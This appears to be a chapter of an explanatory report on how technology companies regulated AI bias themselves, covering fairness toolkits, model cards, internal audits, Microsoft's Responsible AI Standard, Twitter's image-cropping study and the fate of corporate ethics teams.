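Defenders of self-regulation can point out that the companies acted within weeks, while Congress had still passed no law when Amazon's one-year halt was due to end. The halts also outlasted the protests. But the companies gave up fairly little business. Microsoft said it had no American police customers, and only two police forces were known to use Amazon's product in 2019. Each company also decided what its promise covered. In January 2024 the Justice Department disclosed that the FBI was starting a project with Rekognition. The project did not break Amazon's terms if the FBI used the software for something other than matching faces.

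Police could still buy facial recognition after the halts, because specialist vendors such as Clearview AI, NEC and Idemia kept selling it. IBM, Amazon and Microsoft were well known and earned little from police sales, so bad publicity could hurt them more than losing those sales. A specialist whose main customers are police forces has more to lose by stopping sales than from bad publicity. City bans covered every vendor, but applied only to the city's own agencies.

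A false match harms the person misidentified, who is not the software company's customer either. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, for a theft he had not committed, after software wrongly matched his driving licence photograph to a shop's security footage. None of the three companies had supplied the software, so their halts would not have helped him. Williams sued, and in a 2024 settlement the Detroit police agreed not to arrest anyone solely on the basis of a facial recognition result. A federal court can enforce the agreement for four years.

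## Bias toolkits, model documentation and internal review, 2018–2022

Most decisions that affect bias are smaller than the ones IBM, Amazon and Microsoft faced in June 2020 about whether to sell a product. Engineers make them much earlier, when they choose training data or judge a model good enough to release. From 2018, the large developers gave their engineers software for measuring bias, forms for documenting data and models, and procedures for internal review. Engineers and other staff reported using all of these far more by 2025 than in 2019. But each company still chose the measure, set the pass mark and decided what to do about a failure.

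### Bias toolkits

A bias toolkit is software that measures how differently a model treats groups of people, and sometimes tries to reduce the difference. In May 2018, Facebook announced Fairness Flow, a toolkit for internal use only that compared a model's performance across groups. Google released the What-If Tool that September. Its users don't need to write code to change one detail of a person's record and see whether the prediction changes, or to move the cut-off score for each group. Microsoft Research developed Fairlearn, which later became a community project. According to *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* (2022), Fairlearn focuses on systems that distribute opportunities unequally and systems that work worse for some groups.

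IBM's AI Fairness 360, also released in September 2018, was broader. *AI Fairness 360* (Bellamy, Dey and colleagues, 2018) describes more than 70 measures of bias and nine methods of correcting it.

Suppose an employer wants a model to choose whom to interview, and has records of past applicants. The employer first tells the toolkit which groups to compare and which outcome is favourable, here an interview, and then picks a measure. A common one is the selection-rate ratio, which the toolkit calls disparate impact. If the employer interviewed 50% of the men and 30% of the women, the ratio is 30 ÷ 50 = 0.6, well below the 0.8 in the four-fifths guideline that American employment regulators use.

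The next step is to apply a correction. Reweighing, one of the simplest, changes how much each past decision counts in training. The employer interviewed 420 of the 1,000 applicants, or 42%. If sex had made no difference, 42% of the men and 42% of the women would have got an interview. The weight for each group's interviews is the number it would have got at that rate divided by the number it actually got.

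| Past applicants | Actual number | Number if sex made no difference | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men interviewed | 300 | 252 | 0.84 |
| Men rejected | 300 | 348 | 1.16 |
| Women interviewed | 120 | 168 | 1.40 |
| Women rejected | 280 | 232 | 0.83 |

In the weighted data the ratio is 1. A model trained on the data may still favour men, because a feature such as an unbroken career can act as a proxy for sex. The user therefore tests the new model on applicants who were not in the training data. Suppose it selects 44% of the men and 36% of the women, a ratio of 0.82. It agrees with the employer's past decisions in 79% of cases, compared with 80% for the uncorrected model. The employer has to decide whether the improved ratio justifies the loss of one percentage point in accuracy. But accuracy here means agreement with past decisions that may have been biased, so part of the loss may come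 from reducing that bias.

Other methods change how the model learns, or change its answers afterwards. Only methods that change the answers work on a purchased model that the user can't retrain. Bellamy and colleagues compared the nine methods on census, credit and COMPAS data. On the census data, reweighing reduced bias with little loss of accuracy. A method that decides borderline cases in favour of the disadvantaged group reduced bias a good deal but also lowered accuracy significantly. Two other methods that adjust a model's answers had little effect. The results were much less certain for the credit data, which cover only 1,000 people.

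Correcting a model for bias can also be illegal. Since 1991, US law has forbidden employers to use different cut-off scores for different races or sexes on employment tests, so an employer there that adjusted a hiring model's outputs by group risked breaking the law.

Users of the toolkit must also choose the measure themselves, and some measures conflict, as they did over COMPAS. Early versions of IBM's online demonstration asked users to pick a data set, the groups and a measure, which overwhelmed even people who knew AI well. The final version showed five measures at once, which was easier to use but postponed the hardest decision, choosing among them. A team that computes many measures can also report only the ones that its model passes.

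### Datasheets, FactSheets and model cards

Someone who buys or downloads a model usually can't repeat the developer's tests. Under three proposals from 2018, developers would write down what they know.

| Document | Subject | What it should contain |
|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | A data set | Why somebody created it, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, suitable and unsuitable uses, how they distribute it, who maintains it |
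| FactSheet | An AI service on sale | Purpose, performance, safety, security, and the origin of the data and models |
| Model card | A trained model | Model details, intended use, relevant factors such as groups and lighting, metrics, evaluation data, training data, results by group, ethical considerations, caveats and recommendations |

Gebru and colleagues modelled datasheets on the documents that accompany electronic components, and IBM researchers modelled FactSheets on manufacturers' declarations that a product meets a standard. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), by Mitchell, Wu and colleagues including Gebru and Raji, proposed a record of one or two pages for each model. Most of the group worked at Google.

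The results section of a model card should report error rates for combinations of groups as well as for each group separately. Mitchell and colleagues explain why by citing a 1976 lawsuit in which Emma DeGraffenreid and other Black women accused General Motors of discrimination. The court pointed out that the company hired both women and Black people. But the women were white secretaries, and the Black people were men who worked in the factory. A model card that gave results for women and for Black people, but not for Black women, could similarly hide a high error rate for Black women.

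Mitchell and colleagues ask for less about training data in model cards. They accept that a company may be unable to describe the data, and they do not expect it to reveal proprietary methods. This probably made model cards easier for companies to adopt, but a card can therefore report a gap in performance between groups without the information that would explain it.

Mitchell and colleagues hoped that people affected by a model could use its card to seek a remedy. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) reports a concern that the cards suit practitioners and regulators better. This seems right, since a rejected job applicant rarely knows which model assessed her, so cannot look up its card. Mitchell and colleagues also cite the precedent of clinical trials, where reporting results by age, race and sex became standard. The Food and Drug Administration had required this in 1998,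 but no law required a model card.

Many developers wrote model cards. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analysed about 32,000 of them on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Developers filled in the section on training most consistently, and most often neglected those on evaluation, limitations and environmental impact. Publishing a card had a moderate effect on how often people downloaded a model, so developers have some commercial reason to write one, but less reason to fill in the parts that might put users off.

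### From model cards to system cards

A page of error rates can describe a model with a single task, such as the smile detector that was one of Mitchell and colleagues' two worked examples, but it would describe very little of a general-purpose chatbot. For chatbots, developers began to publish system cards, which cover the model together with its filters and other safeguards. OpenAI published one for GPT-4 in March 2023. By 2025 these documents could run to more than 100 pages, as Anthropic's did for Claude Opus 4. Much of their content concerned dangerous capabilities, such as help with weapons, and whether the model deceived people. Tests for bias against groups, the original purpose of the model card, had become a small part of them.

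Companies also decided whether and when to publish model documentation. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4 in July and its model card in August. Customers who used Gemini 2.5 Pro or Grok 4 on the first day therefore lacked the document meant to help them decide whether to use it. OpenAI and Anthropic were still publishing system cards with their main releases in 2026.

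### Internal audits

Writing documentation does not by itself test a system. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) set out a procedure for a company's own auditors to examine a system before launch. Eight of the paper's nine co-authors worked at Google, and the ninth, Raji, was a fellow at the Partnership on AI.

The audit has five stages and is illustrated with an invented consultancy that has two clients. One wants a photo booth that takes a picture when the customer smiles, and the other wants a tool to screen reports of child abuse.

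1. Scoping. The auditors ask what the system is for and whom it could harm, and write an ethical review and a social impact assessment. The photo booth can do little worse than exclude or annoy customers. A mistake by the screening tool can leave a child in danger or break up a family.
2. Mapping. They list everyone involved, interview the engineers, and begin a failure modes and effects analysis, a method from safety engineering that sets out the ways a design could fail. The booth, for instance, may not respond to autistic people or to people whose culture has different rules about smiling.
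3. Artifact collection. They gather the project's documents, including model cards and datasheets, and check what is missing. The data for the smile detector turn out to be about 78% people aged 45 or under.
4. Testing. They try to make the system fail in the ways they have listed, then rank each risk by its likelihood and severity. The booth works worse for some under-represented groups.
5. Reflection. They compare the results with the company's principles, agree on repairs with the engineers, and file the records so that someone could later reconstruct the decisions. The booth might go ahead after retraining on more varied faces, with the smile trigger off unless the customer turns it on. The company might cancel the screening tool.

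Internal auditors can see training data and unfinished models, which Buolamwini and Gebru could not, and they can act before the product harms anyone. Raji and colleagues admit that such auditors share an interest with the company, and that an audit can become a way to manage its reputation. Internal audits control risk in industries such as aviation and pharmaceuticals, but only as one part of a wider system of required checks. American law, for example, requires medical device makers to keep the kind of design records that the audit's last stage imitates.

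Like Google's principles, the procedure does not specify how large a gap between groups is acceptable. Raji and colleagues suggest that the field could develop thresholds, as safety engineers have, but offer none. Both clients are invented, so the paper explains how an audit would work but provides no evidence that one has changed a product.

### Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard

In autumn 2019, Microsoft introduced the first version of a set of internal rules that its product teams had to follow. According to Microsoft's reference guide, a core group of more than 30 people, including lawyers, engineers and researchers, wrote the second version. Microsoft (2022) published it as the *Responsible AI Standard, v2*, with 17 goals under the company's six principles.

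Every AI system needs an impact assessment covering the system's effects on people, organisations and society. The team writes it early, usually while still defining the product, and named reviewers must approve it before development starts. The team updates it at least once a year, and whenever the system gains an intended use or moves to a new stage of release.

The assessment includes questions that identify sensitive uses, which Microsoft defines as those that could affect someone's legal position or opportunities in life, injure people physically or psychologically, or threaten human rights. According to Microsoft's *Put responsible AI frameworks in action*, a trained employee called a Responsible AI Champ then gathers the facts with the Office of Responsible AI, which runs the programme, and looks for guidance from similar past cases. If there is none, or the case needs more expertise,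 it goes to a working group of Aether, the company's advisory committee on AI ethics. Microsoft had built something like the committees and precedents that Mittelstadt admired in medicine, though without a medical board's power to punish.

The fairness goal comes closest to answering the questions that Google's phrase "unfair bias" left open. The team must identify groups that might get worse service, including combinations such as older women. Then, before testing, it chooses its measures and writes down two targets, a minimum performance for every group and a maximum difference between groups.

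Suppose a team building speech recognition decides that the system must get at least 85% of words right for every group, with a gap of no more than 5 points between groups. The system scores 92% for one group and 84% for another, missing both targets, so the team must reconsider its data and design. If the gap remains, the team must document any "justifiable factors", such as background noise, and tell customers which groups may get worse service, but this goal does not require it to hold the product back.

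This still improves on a one-line principle. A team that has written down a limit of 5 points cannot later accept 8 without leaving a record, although it could have set the limit at 10 in the first place. Customers are told about the remaining gaps, but the people who get worse service may never see the notice.

Some of the rules came from failures that outsiders had found. Microsoft (2022) recounts in *Microsoft's framework for building AI systems responsibly* that an academic study in March 2020 found that speech-to-text products from across the industry had error rates for some Black communities nearly double those for white users. Microsoft realised that its own testing had not covered enough of the variation in how people speak, hired a sociolinguist and set out to collect more varied recordings. It used what it learned to write a procedure for other teams into the Standard.

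In June 2022 Microsoft announced changes to its Face service, a set of face-analysis tools that other companies build into their products. It said it would withdraw the features that guessed a person's emotional state, gender, age, smile, facial hair, hair and makeup, and gave existing customers until 30 June 2023 to stop using them. New customers had to apply for permission to use the features that identify people or check their identity.

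Microsoft objected to emotion recognition on the grounds that scientists do not agree on what emotions are, and that inferring them from faces does not work reliably across regions, groups and uses. More training data would not have settled the objection. Fitness for purpose is a separate goal in the Standard, and a system can fail it even if it treats every group alike. Microsoft had greatly improved its gender classification feature in 2018, after the Gender Shades audit, but still withdrew it in 2022.

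Defenders of self-regulation can fairly cite this case, since Microsoft gave up features it was selling. But Microsoft kept the technology in its accessibility tools, including Seeing AI, an app that describes the surroundings to people with poor sight (Fortune, 2022). Emotional AI's *Statement about Microsoft's new "Responsible AI Standard"* points out that the company had promised only to end "open-ended API access" to emotion recognition, meaning access for any developer who signed up. Microsoft could still use the technology itself or offer it under tighter conditions.

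### Twitter's image-cropping study and bias bounty

Twitter published much more detail about its examination of one of its algorithms. Since 2018, the algorithm had automatically cropped photographs around the point where a model predicted that people would look first. In September 2020, users posted examples of it cropping out Black people and keeping white people. The company replied in *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* (2020) that its tests so far had shown no racial or gender bias, but that it should have anticipated the potential for harm.

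Those tests used only 200 comparisons for each pair of groups, so chance alone could move the result by about 7 percentage points either way, and a moderate bias could easily have been missed. In *Image Cropping on Twitter* (2021), Twitter employees Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra reported a larger test. They placed photographs of two celebrities, one from each group, side by side and recorded which person the model picked. They did this 10,000 times for each pair of groups, which reduced the uncertainty to about 1 percentage point. A model with no preference would pick each group half the time. The last column below shows the selection-rate ratio used in the hiring example.

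| Comparison | How often the model picked the first group | Ratio of the lower rate to the higher |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 58% | 42 ÷ 58 = 0.72 |
| White and Black people | 54% | 46 ÷ 54 = 0.85 |
| White and Black women | 57% | 43 ÷ 57 = 0.75 |
| White and Black men | 52% | 48 ÷ 52 = 0.92 |
| White women and Black men | 63.5% | 36.5 ÷ 63.5 = 0.57 |

The preference for white people that prompted the complaints would pass the four-fifths test, a hiring guideline that did not apply to Twitter. The comparison of white women with Black men would fail it badly. A company that tested only for race, with a threshold of 0.8, could have announced that its model was fair.

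Yee and colleagues also looked for causes. When the model scored each photograph separately, its bias towards white men became a bias towards Black men. They speculate that this may be because many of the photographs had dark backgrounds, against which light skin stood out. They also noticed that the cropping rule magnified small differences. If two people score 0.51 and 0.49, the model always centres the crop on the first, and everyone who sees the photograph sees that crop.

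Users had also complained that the model cropped to women's bodies. In a sample of 100 photographs of women and 100 of men, it missed the head in at most three of each, usually because it focused on something like the number on a sports shirt. This small sample gives no sign that the model treated women differently in this respect.

Yee and colleagues recommended that Twitter stop using the model to crop images because, even if it picked every group equally often, it would still decide for users how to present themselves. Twitter largely agreed. It began showing standard photographs in full on its phone apps, and concluded in *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021) that how to crop an image is "a decision best made by people". None of the nine corrections in IBM's toolkit could have led to that decision, because all of them are meant for a model that will stay in use.

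Twitter also published its code, but *Auditing saliency cropping algorithms* found that the company had given inconsistent accounts of the training data. A research paper listed three public data sets, while a blog post mentioned additional data from third parties, a discrepancy that a datasheet would have cleared up.

That summer Twitter paid outsiders to look for more problems, much as software companies pay hackers who report security flaws. Rumman Chowdhury, who led its ethics team, had the idea at DEF CON, a hacking conference. She got approval from the chief technology officer and had about a month to decide whether to go ahead (Tech Brew, 2021). Entrants had a week, from 30 July to 6 August 2021. The judges awarded points according to the kind of harm, and marked entrants' arguments for why a problem mattered as well as their code.

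The winner generated altered versions of faces and showed that the model favoured slimmer, younger, more feminine and lighter-skinned ones. Other entrants found that it rarely picked people with white hair and favoured English text over Arabic. Twitter acknowledged that these biases went beyond race and gender, which its own study had covered, and planned to use the scoring scheme in its internal reviews. The company's new owner closed the ethics team in November 2022.

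AlgorithmWatch's *Twitter's algorithmic bias bug bounty could be the way forward* praised the experiment but objected that Twitter had chosen a fairly unimportant algorithm, which anyone could already test by posting pictures and which Twitter had begun to abandon. The models that ranked posts and matched advertisements to users mattered much more, but the company did not open those. Twitter offered only $7,000 in prizes, shared between five winners, and learned in a week about several biases that its own researchers had not tested for. This suggests that the method would be worth trying on a more important algorithm.

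### How widely companies use these methods

Companies' descriptions of their procedures don't show whether engineers follow them. The best overview of actual practice is *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn et al., August 2026), which reviews 161 studies of people who develop AI in companies. The reviewers searched computer science and other databases for peer-reviewed work published between 2018 and August 2025, followed the citations until they found nothing new, and sorted the findings into themes. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research, and Microsoft's toolkit and internal rules are part of the subject, but the review is quite critical of the industry.

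Studies of AI developers show a marked change around 2023. In earlier studies, many developers had never tested for bias or heard of the toolkits for doing so, and those who did test often acted on their own initiative or after a public embarrassment. In later studies, participants described regular testing procedures and jobs devoted to responsible AI. They used Fairlearn, AI Fairness 360 and the What-If Tool, and adapted them to their own products. More of them used model cards and datasheets, and some companies counted good documentation towards employees' performance targets.

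Much of this evidence compares different people in different years, so the later studies may simply have recruited participants who cared more about AI ethics. One study avoids this problem by using the same 26 practitioners, interviewed in 2020 and again in 2023. They perceived a broad shift towards taking AI ethics seriously.

Large problems remain. More than 120 of the 161 studies report that staff lack the necessary knowledge or training, even when responsible AI is their job. In one study, participants tried to remove bias by deleting the column for sex, which leaves in other features that act as proxies for it. In another, many participants ran every measure in a toolkit without understanding them and picked some to justify their model, a misuse that toolkits with many measures make possible.

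More than 120 studies also describe a lack of company support. Internal review relies on responsible AI teams to raise objections, but these teams are short of staff and have to fit into schedules that product teams set. In some studies, participants had time only for superficial tests, and managers resisted work that would delay a launch. Start-ups have even less room for this work.

Over 100 studies found that the tools and guidelines did not fit practitioners' work. Hospitals, banks and newspapers need to guard against different failures, but most toolkits are general. A toolkit that compares selection rates, for example, does little to help judge whether a chatbot's tone is manipulative. Most toolkits also focus on a model's outputs and give little help with earlier decisions, such as what to predict or how to label the data.

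Two-thirds of the studies in the review used interviews, and only two ran controlled experiments, so the review records what people say about their work and cannot establish whether their products became less biased. Only nine studies included participants from Asia. Most of the reviewed studies concern older kinds of machine learning, and Deng and colleagues call for research inside companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whose practices they consider under-studied.

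The review's findings lend some support to both sides of the dispute over binding rules. Practitioners often win their managers' support by pointing to regulation, including laws not yet in force. European participants were more aware of these issues than other participants, and often attributed this to the EU's data protection law. Privacy, the subject with the most established law, came first in surveys that asked practitioners to rank their concerns. So some of what companies do voluntarily probably depends on the law they expect.

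Even in finance, recruitment and healthcare, where discrimination and privacy laws already applied, organisations often formally required fairness testing without giving anyone the skills or support to do it. Deng and colleagues compare this with American employers' response to anti-discrimination law. The employers created personnel departments and complaint procedures, which courts accepted as evidence of good conduct even where little else had changed.

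## Ethics staff inside the companies, 2018–2024

From about 2018, the large AI developers created jobs, committees and whole teams to run bias tests, read impact assessments and occasionally advise product teams to delay a launch. Most of these staff could only give advice, and product managers or senior executives decided what to release. In 2020 and 2021, Google parted on bitter terms with the two leaders of its best-known ethics team. Between 2022 and 2024, Twitter, Microsoft, Meta and Google each closed or broke up such a team.

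### Who could stop a product

Microsoft had the most elaborate arrangement. Eric Horvitz, a director of its research labs, and Brad Smith, its president, founded the Aether committee in 2016. According to *Aether Committee*, a page on Horvitz's website, one of the committee's working groups defined sensitive uses and began reviewing them before release. Horvitz told a conference in April 2018 that "this committee has teeth" and that Microsoft had cut off significant sales over ethical concerns, according to Cosmic Log's *Microsoft is turning down some sales over AI ethics* (2018). A clarified CIO Dive report described these as sales to potential customers, so Microsoft was turning down new business, which is easier than cancelling a contract. Aether also helped write the company's internal policy on Defense Department contracts, according to VentureBeat's *How Microsoft, OpenAI, and OECD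 are putting AI ethics principles into practice*.

In 2019 Microsoft moved the reviews to the new Office of Responsible AI, and Aether went back to giving advice. Its experts studied GPT-4, for instance, months before its public release. According to Microsoft, the senior leadership team makes the final decision on the most sensitive cases. The Responsible AI Champs, who do this work alongside their regular jobs, focus on "informing decision-makers, instead of policing". A separate ethics and society team of engineers, designers and philosophers helped product teams work out what the principles meant for particular designs.

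Google's Ethical AI team, led by Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, published research such as the model card proposal but had no authority over products. A separate Responsible Innovation team carried out the first stage of Google's product reviews.

There is good evidence that at least some company ethics bodies influenced business decisions. Reuters reported in 2021 that a committee of about 20 people in Google's cloud division had voted unanimously against helping a financial firm decide whom to lend to. The committee feared that a system trained on past lending would repeat past discrimination, and it stopped taking projects that assessed creditworthiness until the problem was resolved.

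Google was hurrying to release its chatbot Bard in response to ChatGPT. The New York Times reported in April 2023 that two members of Google's Responsible Innovation team had recommended blocking the release, and that the team's director, Jen Gennai, had removed the recommendation and played down the risks. Gennai replied that she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added some risks. She also said that because Bard was an experiment, the reviewers were not supposed to judge whether it should go ahead. Google said it released Bard only as a limited experiment because of the internal debate.

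| Team | Main work | Could it stop a product? |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's Aether committee | Advising senior leaders; reviewing sensitive uses until 2019 | No, but leaders declined or limited some deals after its reviews |
| Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI | Internal rules; reviewing sensitive uses | Partly; senior leaders decided the hardest cases |
| Microsoft's ethics and society team | Helping designers apply the principles | No |
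| Google's Ethical AI team | Research | No |
| Google's Responsible Innovation team | Reviewing products against the principles | Partly; senior executives decided the hardest cases |
| Facebook's Responsible AI team | Fairness research and tools | No; product teams chose whether to run the tests |
| Twitter's META team | Studying Twitter's own algorithms | No, but Twitter largely followed its advice on image cropping |

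META stood for machine learning ethics, transparency and accountability, and the team was unrelated to the company Meta. Besides the cropping study, it published evidence in 2021 that Twitter's ranking algorithm amplified right-leaning politicians more than left-leaning ones in six of seven countries. The team could publish this evidence only because Twitter's managers allowed it.

### What the job was like

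For *Owning Ethics* (2019), Metcalf, Moss and boyd interviewed 17 people who were in charge of ethics at large technology companies or had made it a personal mission. They call these people "ethics owners", because in corporate jargon the owner of a project oversees it across departments. The interviewees had to turn outsiders' criticism into procedures that their companies would accept.

Metcalf and colleagues argue that three common beliefs in Silicon Valley limited which procedures were acceptable. The first is that the cleverest people should solve a problem, which leaves ethical judgement to engineers and makes it easy to dismiss legislators who don't understand the technology. The second is that most problems have a technical solution, which favours checklists and software that let a team feel it has "done" ethics. The third is that the market rewards good products, so ethical work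 must not cost much. One executive worried that following rules that competitors ignored would put a company at a disadvantage, the same reasoning as in the two-firm game.

They also describe how procedures can fail even when everyone follows them. Before the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster in 1986, NASA's engineers and managers followed the rules for assessing each risk but gradually came to accept warning signs as normal. Technology companies, unlike NASA, had not agreed on which harms were intolerable. They also learned mostly from each other's scandals, because they rarely talked about products they had decided not to launch. This weakens one argument for self-regulation, which is that companies can try out practices and others can learn from them.

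For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2021), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people from 19 organisations in late 2019. Eleven of the 26 did their responsible AI work as volunteers on top of their official jobs, and 14 worked alone. Some had trouble getting credit for this work in performance reviews. Interviewees most commonly said that their organisations acted only under pressure from the press or the law. Some staff used this pressure by asking in meetings, "What if ProPublica found out about ...?" A few organisations reviewed systems before anyone complained.

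Rakova and colleagues then gave a description of a typical company to 13 small groups at a workshop and asked what would improve it. Several groups wanted people at many levels, from individual employees to board members, to be able to veto a system, with no way for anyone to overrule the veto on other grounds. The participants had chosen to attend a workshop on responsible AI, so this was hardly a neutral panel. (One of the study's four authors, Rumman Chowdhury, went on to lead Twitter's META team, which had no veto.)

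*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) gives the most detailed account of the obstacles ethics staff faced. It draws on 25 interviews, 21 of them with people who had worked on responsible AI. Their colleagues were usually friendly but had launch dates to meet, and often asked for an ethics review only after they had trained the model, when changing it would cause a delay. A former engineer said that sometimes no vice-president would support the ethics team if it got in the way of a launch.

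Performance targets caused further trouble because companies judged product teams on numbers such as revenue and monthly users, neither of which measures avoided harm. One intern had to find proof that leaving a feature alone would lose the company more money than slowing it down, and never saw any. Engineers who tried a fairness toolkit asked whether they needed a score of 80% or 85%, and the ethics staff had no answer. One interviewee avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and instead offered to help teams make a better product.

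Ethics staff had little formal power, so they relied on personal relationships, which reorganisations kept destroying. One intern had three bosses in three months. Many product managers may not have known that the ethics staff existed. Ali and colleagues asked ten product managers they knew at large companies, and of the six who replied, only one had heard of a responsible AI team at their company.

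This left individual employees to take the risk of raising concerns. One employee, called Dave in the study, had started his company's AI ethics work. He left because he expected to discover a serious problem just before a launch and have to blow the whistle without protection. Interviewees, many of whom mentioned Gebru, thought the risk was greater for people from marginalised groups, who were often the most committed to the work and faced more hostility when they spoke up.

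A small minority of interviewees described a better process, in which every product began with a mandatory impact assessment and a committee had to approve sensitive uses. They mostly liked it. The study does not name the companies, but this process closely resembles Microsoft's. Interviewees agreed that regulation would make executives take the work more seriously, especially if it came with fines, and would give engineers a standard to meet. Some worried about crude rules, such as one requiring every platform to collect its users' demographic details.

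It is hard to know how typical these experiences were. Ali and colleagues approached more than 150 people, and many refused because of confidentiality agreements or advice from company lawyers. Unhappy employees may have been more willing to talk, but those with the worst experiences may also have been the least free to describe them. None of the three studies compared products from companies with and without ethics staff, but all three, like the review of 161 studies, reported that such staff lacked time and authority.

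Giving ethics staff more authority might not settle every disagreement. For *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026) interviewed 14 people working on AI systems to combat human trafficking, where nearly everyone is committed to a social purpose. Participants still dropped or postponed some ethical concerns, partly because police officers, charities and compliance staff noticed different problems and judged them differently. Commercial pressure therefore probably explains only part of what ethics staff at technology companies experienced.

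### Gebru's and Mitchell's departures from Google

In autumn 2020, Gebru and Mitchell wrote a paper with the linguist Emily Bender and others about large language models, the technology behind chatbots. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* argued that building ever larger models used a great deal of energy, and that the models absorbed prejudices from internet text too vast for anyone to check. It also argued that the models' fluent writing could mislead readers into thinking the software understood it. Google was already using such models in its search engine.

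Google and Gebru gave different accounts of what followed. Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI research, told staff that reviewers had received the paper a day before the conference deadline, though the company required two weeks' notice. The reviewers found that it ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. According to Dean, Gebru then said she would leave unless Google met conditions that included telling her whom the managers had consulted, so Google accepted her resignation.

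Gebru said Google fired her. In her account, managers told her to withdraw the paper or remove the Google employees' names, and would not tell her who had objected. She replied that she would remove her name if they explained the process, and that otherwise she would agree on a leaving date after her holiday. In early December, while she was away, Google ended her employment immediately. It cited an email to colleagues in which she had criticised the company's record on diversity.

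Google said Gebru had resigned, while she said she had been fired. Both accounts agree that she had offered to leave on certain terms and that Google chose a date she had not accepted. Well over a thousand Google employees signed a letter of protest. The chief executive, Sundar Pichai, apologised for how the episode had made some employees feel, but did not concede that the company had fired her.

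The dispute over the paper matters more for self-regulation. Google had a point about the energy figures. In 2021 David Patterson and colleagues, mostly at Google, calculated that one emissions estimate quoted in the paper was 88 times too high for an efficient company like Google. But researchers can normally correct such errors during peer review, and the conference accepted the paper. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, wrote that Google's reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive information and never for the quality of the literature review. Reuters found that in 2020 Google added a review of "sensitive topics", in which researchers consulted legal, policy and public relations staff. In at least three cases, managers or reviewers had asked researchers not to portray Google's technology negatively.

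Mitchell protested publicly about Gebru's treatment. In January 2021 Google locked her out of her work account, and in February it fired her, saying she had moved confidential business documents and other employees' private data outside the company. According to Axios, she had been using software to search her messages for evidence that Google had discriminated against Gebru. Mitchell said she had tried to use her position to raise concerns about race and gender inequity. Both accounts could be true, since an employee who doesn't trust the company to investigate itself might copy confidential files, and doing so is a common reason for dismissal.

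That month Google put Marian Croak, an experienced engineering executive, in charge of a new centre that brought its responsible AI researchers together, and linked senior executives' pay partly to diversity goals. Dean also promised a clearer process for approving papers, and managers later described a questionnaire that researchers would use to find out early whether a project needed extra review. Google did not publish the findings of its inquiry into Gebru's departure and kept the right to block a paper.

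Dean pointed out that Google had approved dozens of papers by Gebru and her colleagues, so the company tolerated a good deal of criticism. The case suggests that it tolerated less when the criticism concerned a technology on which it expected to build its business. Microsoft, which employed Gebru at the time of Gender Shades, had let her publish an embarrassing audit of a fairly minor product. Google suffered for its decision. Samy Bengio, who had managed both women, resigned in April 2021, and the conference that had accepted the paper suspended Google's sponsorship. Leaving is still the main form of protest open to ethics staff, as the resignations at Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026 showed.

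### Facebook's fairness team and misinformation

An ethics team can do careful work and still miss a company's most serious problems if executives define its job narrowly. Karen Hao argued in MIT Technology Review in March 2021 that this had happened at Facebook. Its Responsible AI team concentrated on bias, and its remit excluded misinformation and political polarisation. A former researcher told Hao that his team's studies had repeatedly found that models designed to maximise engagement increased polarisation. Reducing polarisation would have lowered engagement and slowed growth. Work on bias threatened growth less and helped Facebook answer politicians who accused it of suppressing conservative views.

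Facebook replied that other, much larger teams worked on misinformation, so it made no sense to blame the Responsible AI team for neglecting it. That is a fair defence of the team, since any big company has to divide up its work, but a weaker one of Facebook. Hao had complained that nobody with a mandate to question the ranking models could make the company accept less engagement.

Her article also described a dispute over what fairness meant. If 10% of one group's posts are false and 5% of another's, a detector that works equally well on both groups will flag about twice as many posts from the first. The fairness team's guidance treated this as fair. According to the former researcher, Facebook's policy staff, who worked in the department that dealt with politicians, wanted the detectors to affect conservatives no more than liberals, and they could block a model on fairness grounds if it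 failed this test. He said they once blocked a detector of medical misinformation that had reduced the reach of anti-vaccine campaigns.

### The closures

| Team | What happened | The company's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter's META team, November 2022 | Closed in layoffs of about half the company's staff, a week after Elon Musk bought it | Twitter was losing more than $4 million a day |
| Microsoft's ethics and society team, March 2023 | Closed, after an earlier cut from about 30 people at its peak to about seven | More people in product teams were now accountable for the principles |
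| Meta's Responsible AI team, November 2023 | Most members moved to the generative AI product group, others to AI infrastructure | Staff would be closer to the development of core products |
| Google, January and April 2024 | Most of the Responsible Innovation team moved to trust and safety; responsible AI researchers moved to Google DeepMind | Researchers would be closer to where the company builds its models |

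Apart from Twitter, the companies gave much the same reason, that the work was moving closer to the products. The interviews with ethics staff partly support this idea. Ali and colleagues' participants had the best results when they joined a project early, and an employee who sits with the product team is almost certain to be involved early. But an employee who works for a product manager may find it harder to tell that manager to miss a launch date.

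The closure at Microsoft is the best documented. For *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*, Platformer obtained a recording of a meeting held after the first cut, in October 2022. John Montgomery, a vice-president for AI, told the team that the chief executive and the chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, were putting very high pressure on the company to get OpenAI's newest models to customers quickly, and that much of the team was moving to other parts of Microsoft as a result. He declined an employee's request to reconsider, and said that the team was not going away but "evolving", with more of the work happening in product teams. He closed the team five months later.

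Montgomery gave two explanations at the same meeting, speed and better integration, and the company repeated only better integration in public. Both explanations could be true, but speed gives managers a reason to want fewer objections.

A memo from the team shows how hard it is for outsiders to judge what was lost. In 2022 its members warned that Bing Image Creator, which makes pictures from text, could imitate living artists almost perfectly if a user typed in their names, and suggested blocking those names. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft launched the tool in test countries without blocking them. Microsoft said it had modified the tool before launch to address the memo's concerns, but it did not list the changes, so outsiders could not tell how far it had acted on the memo.

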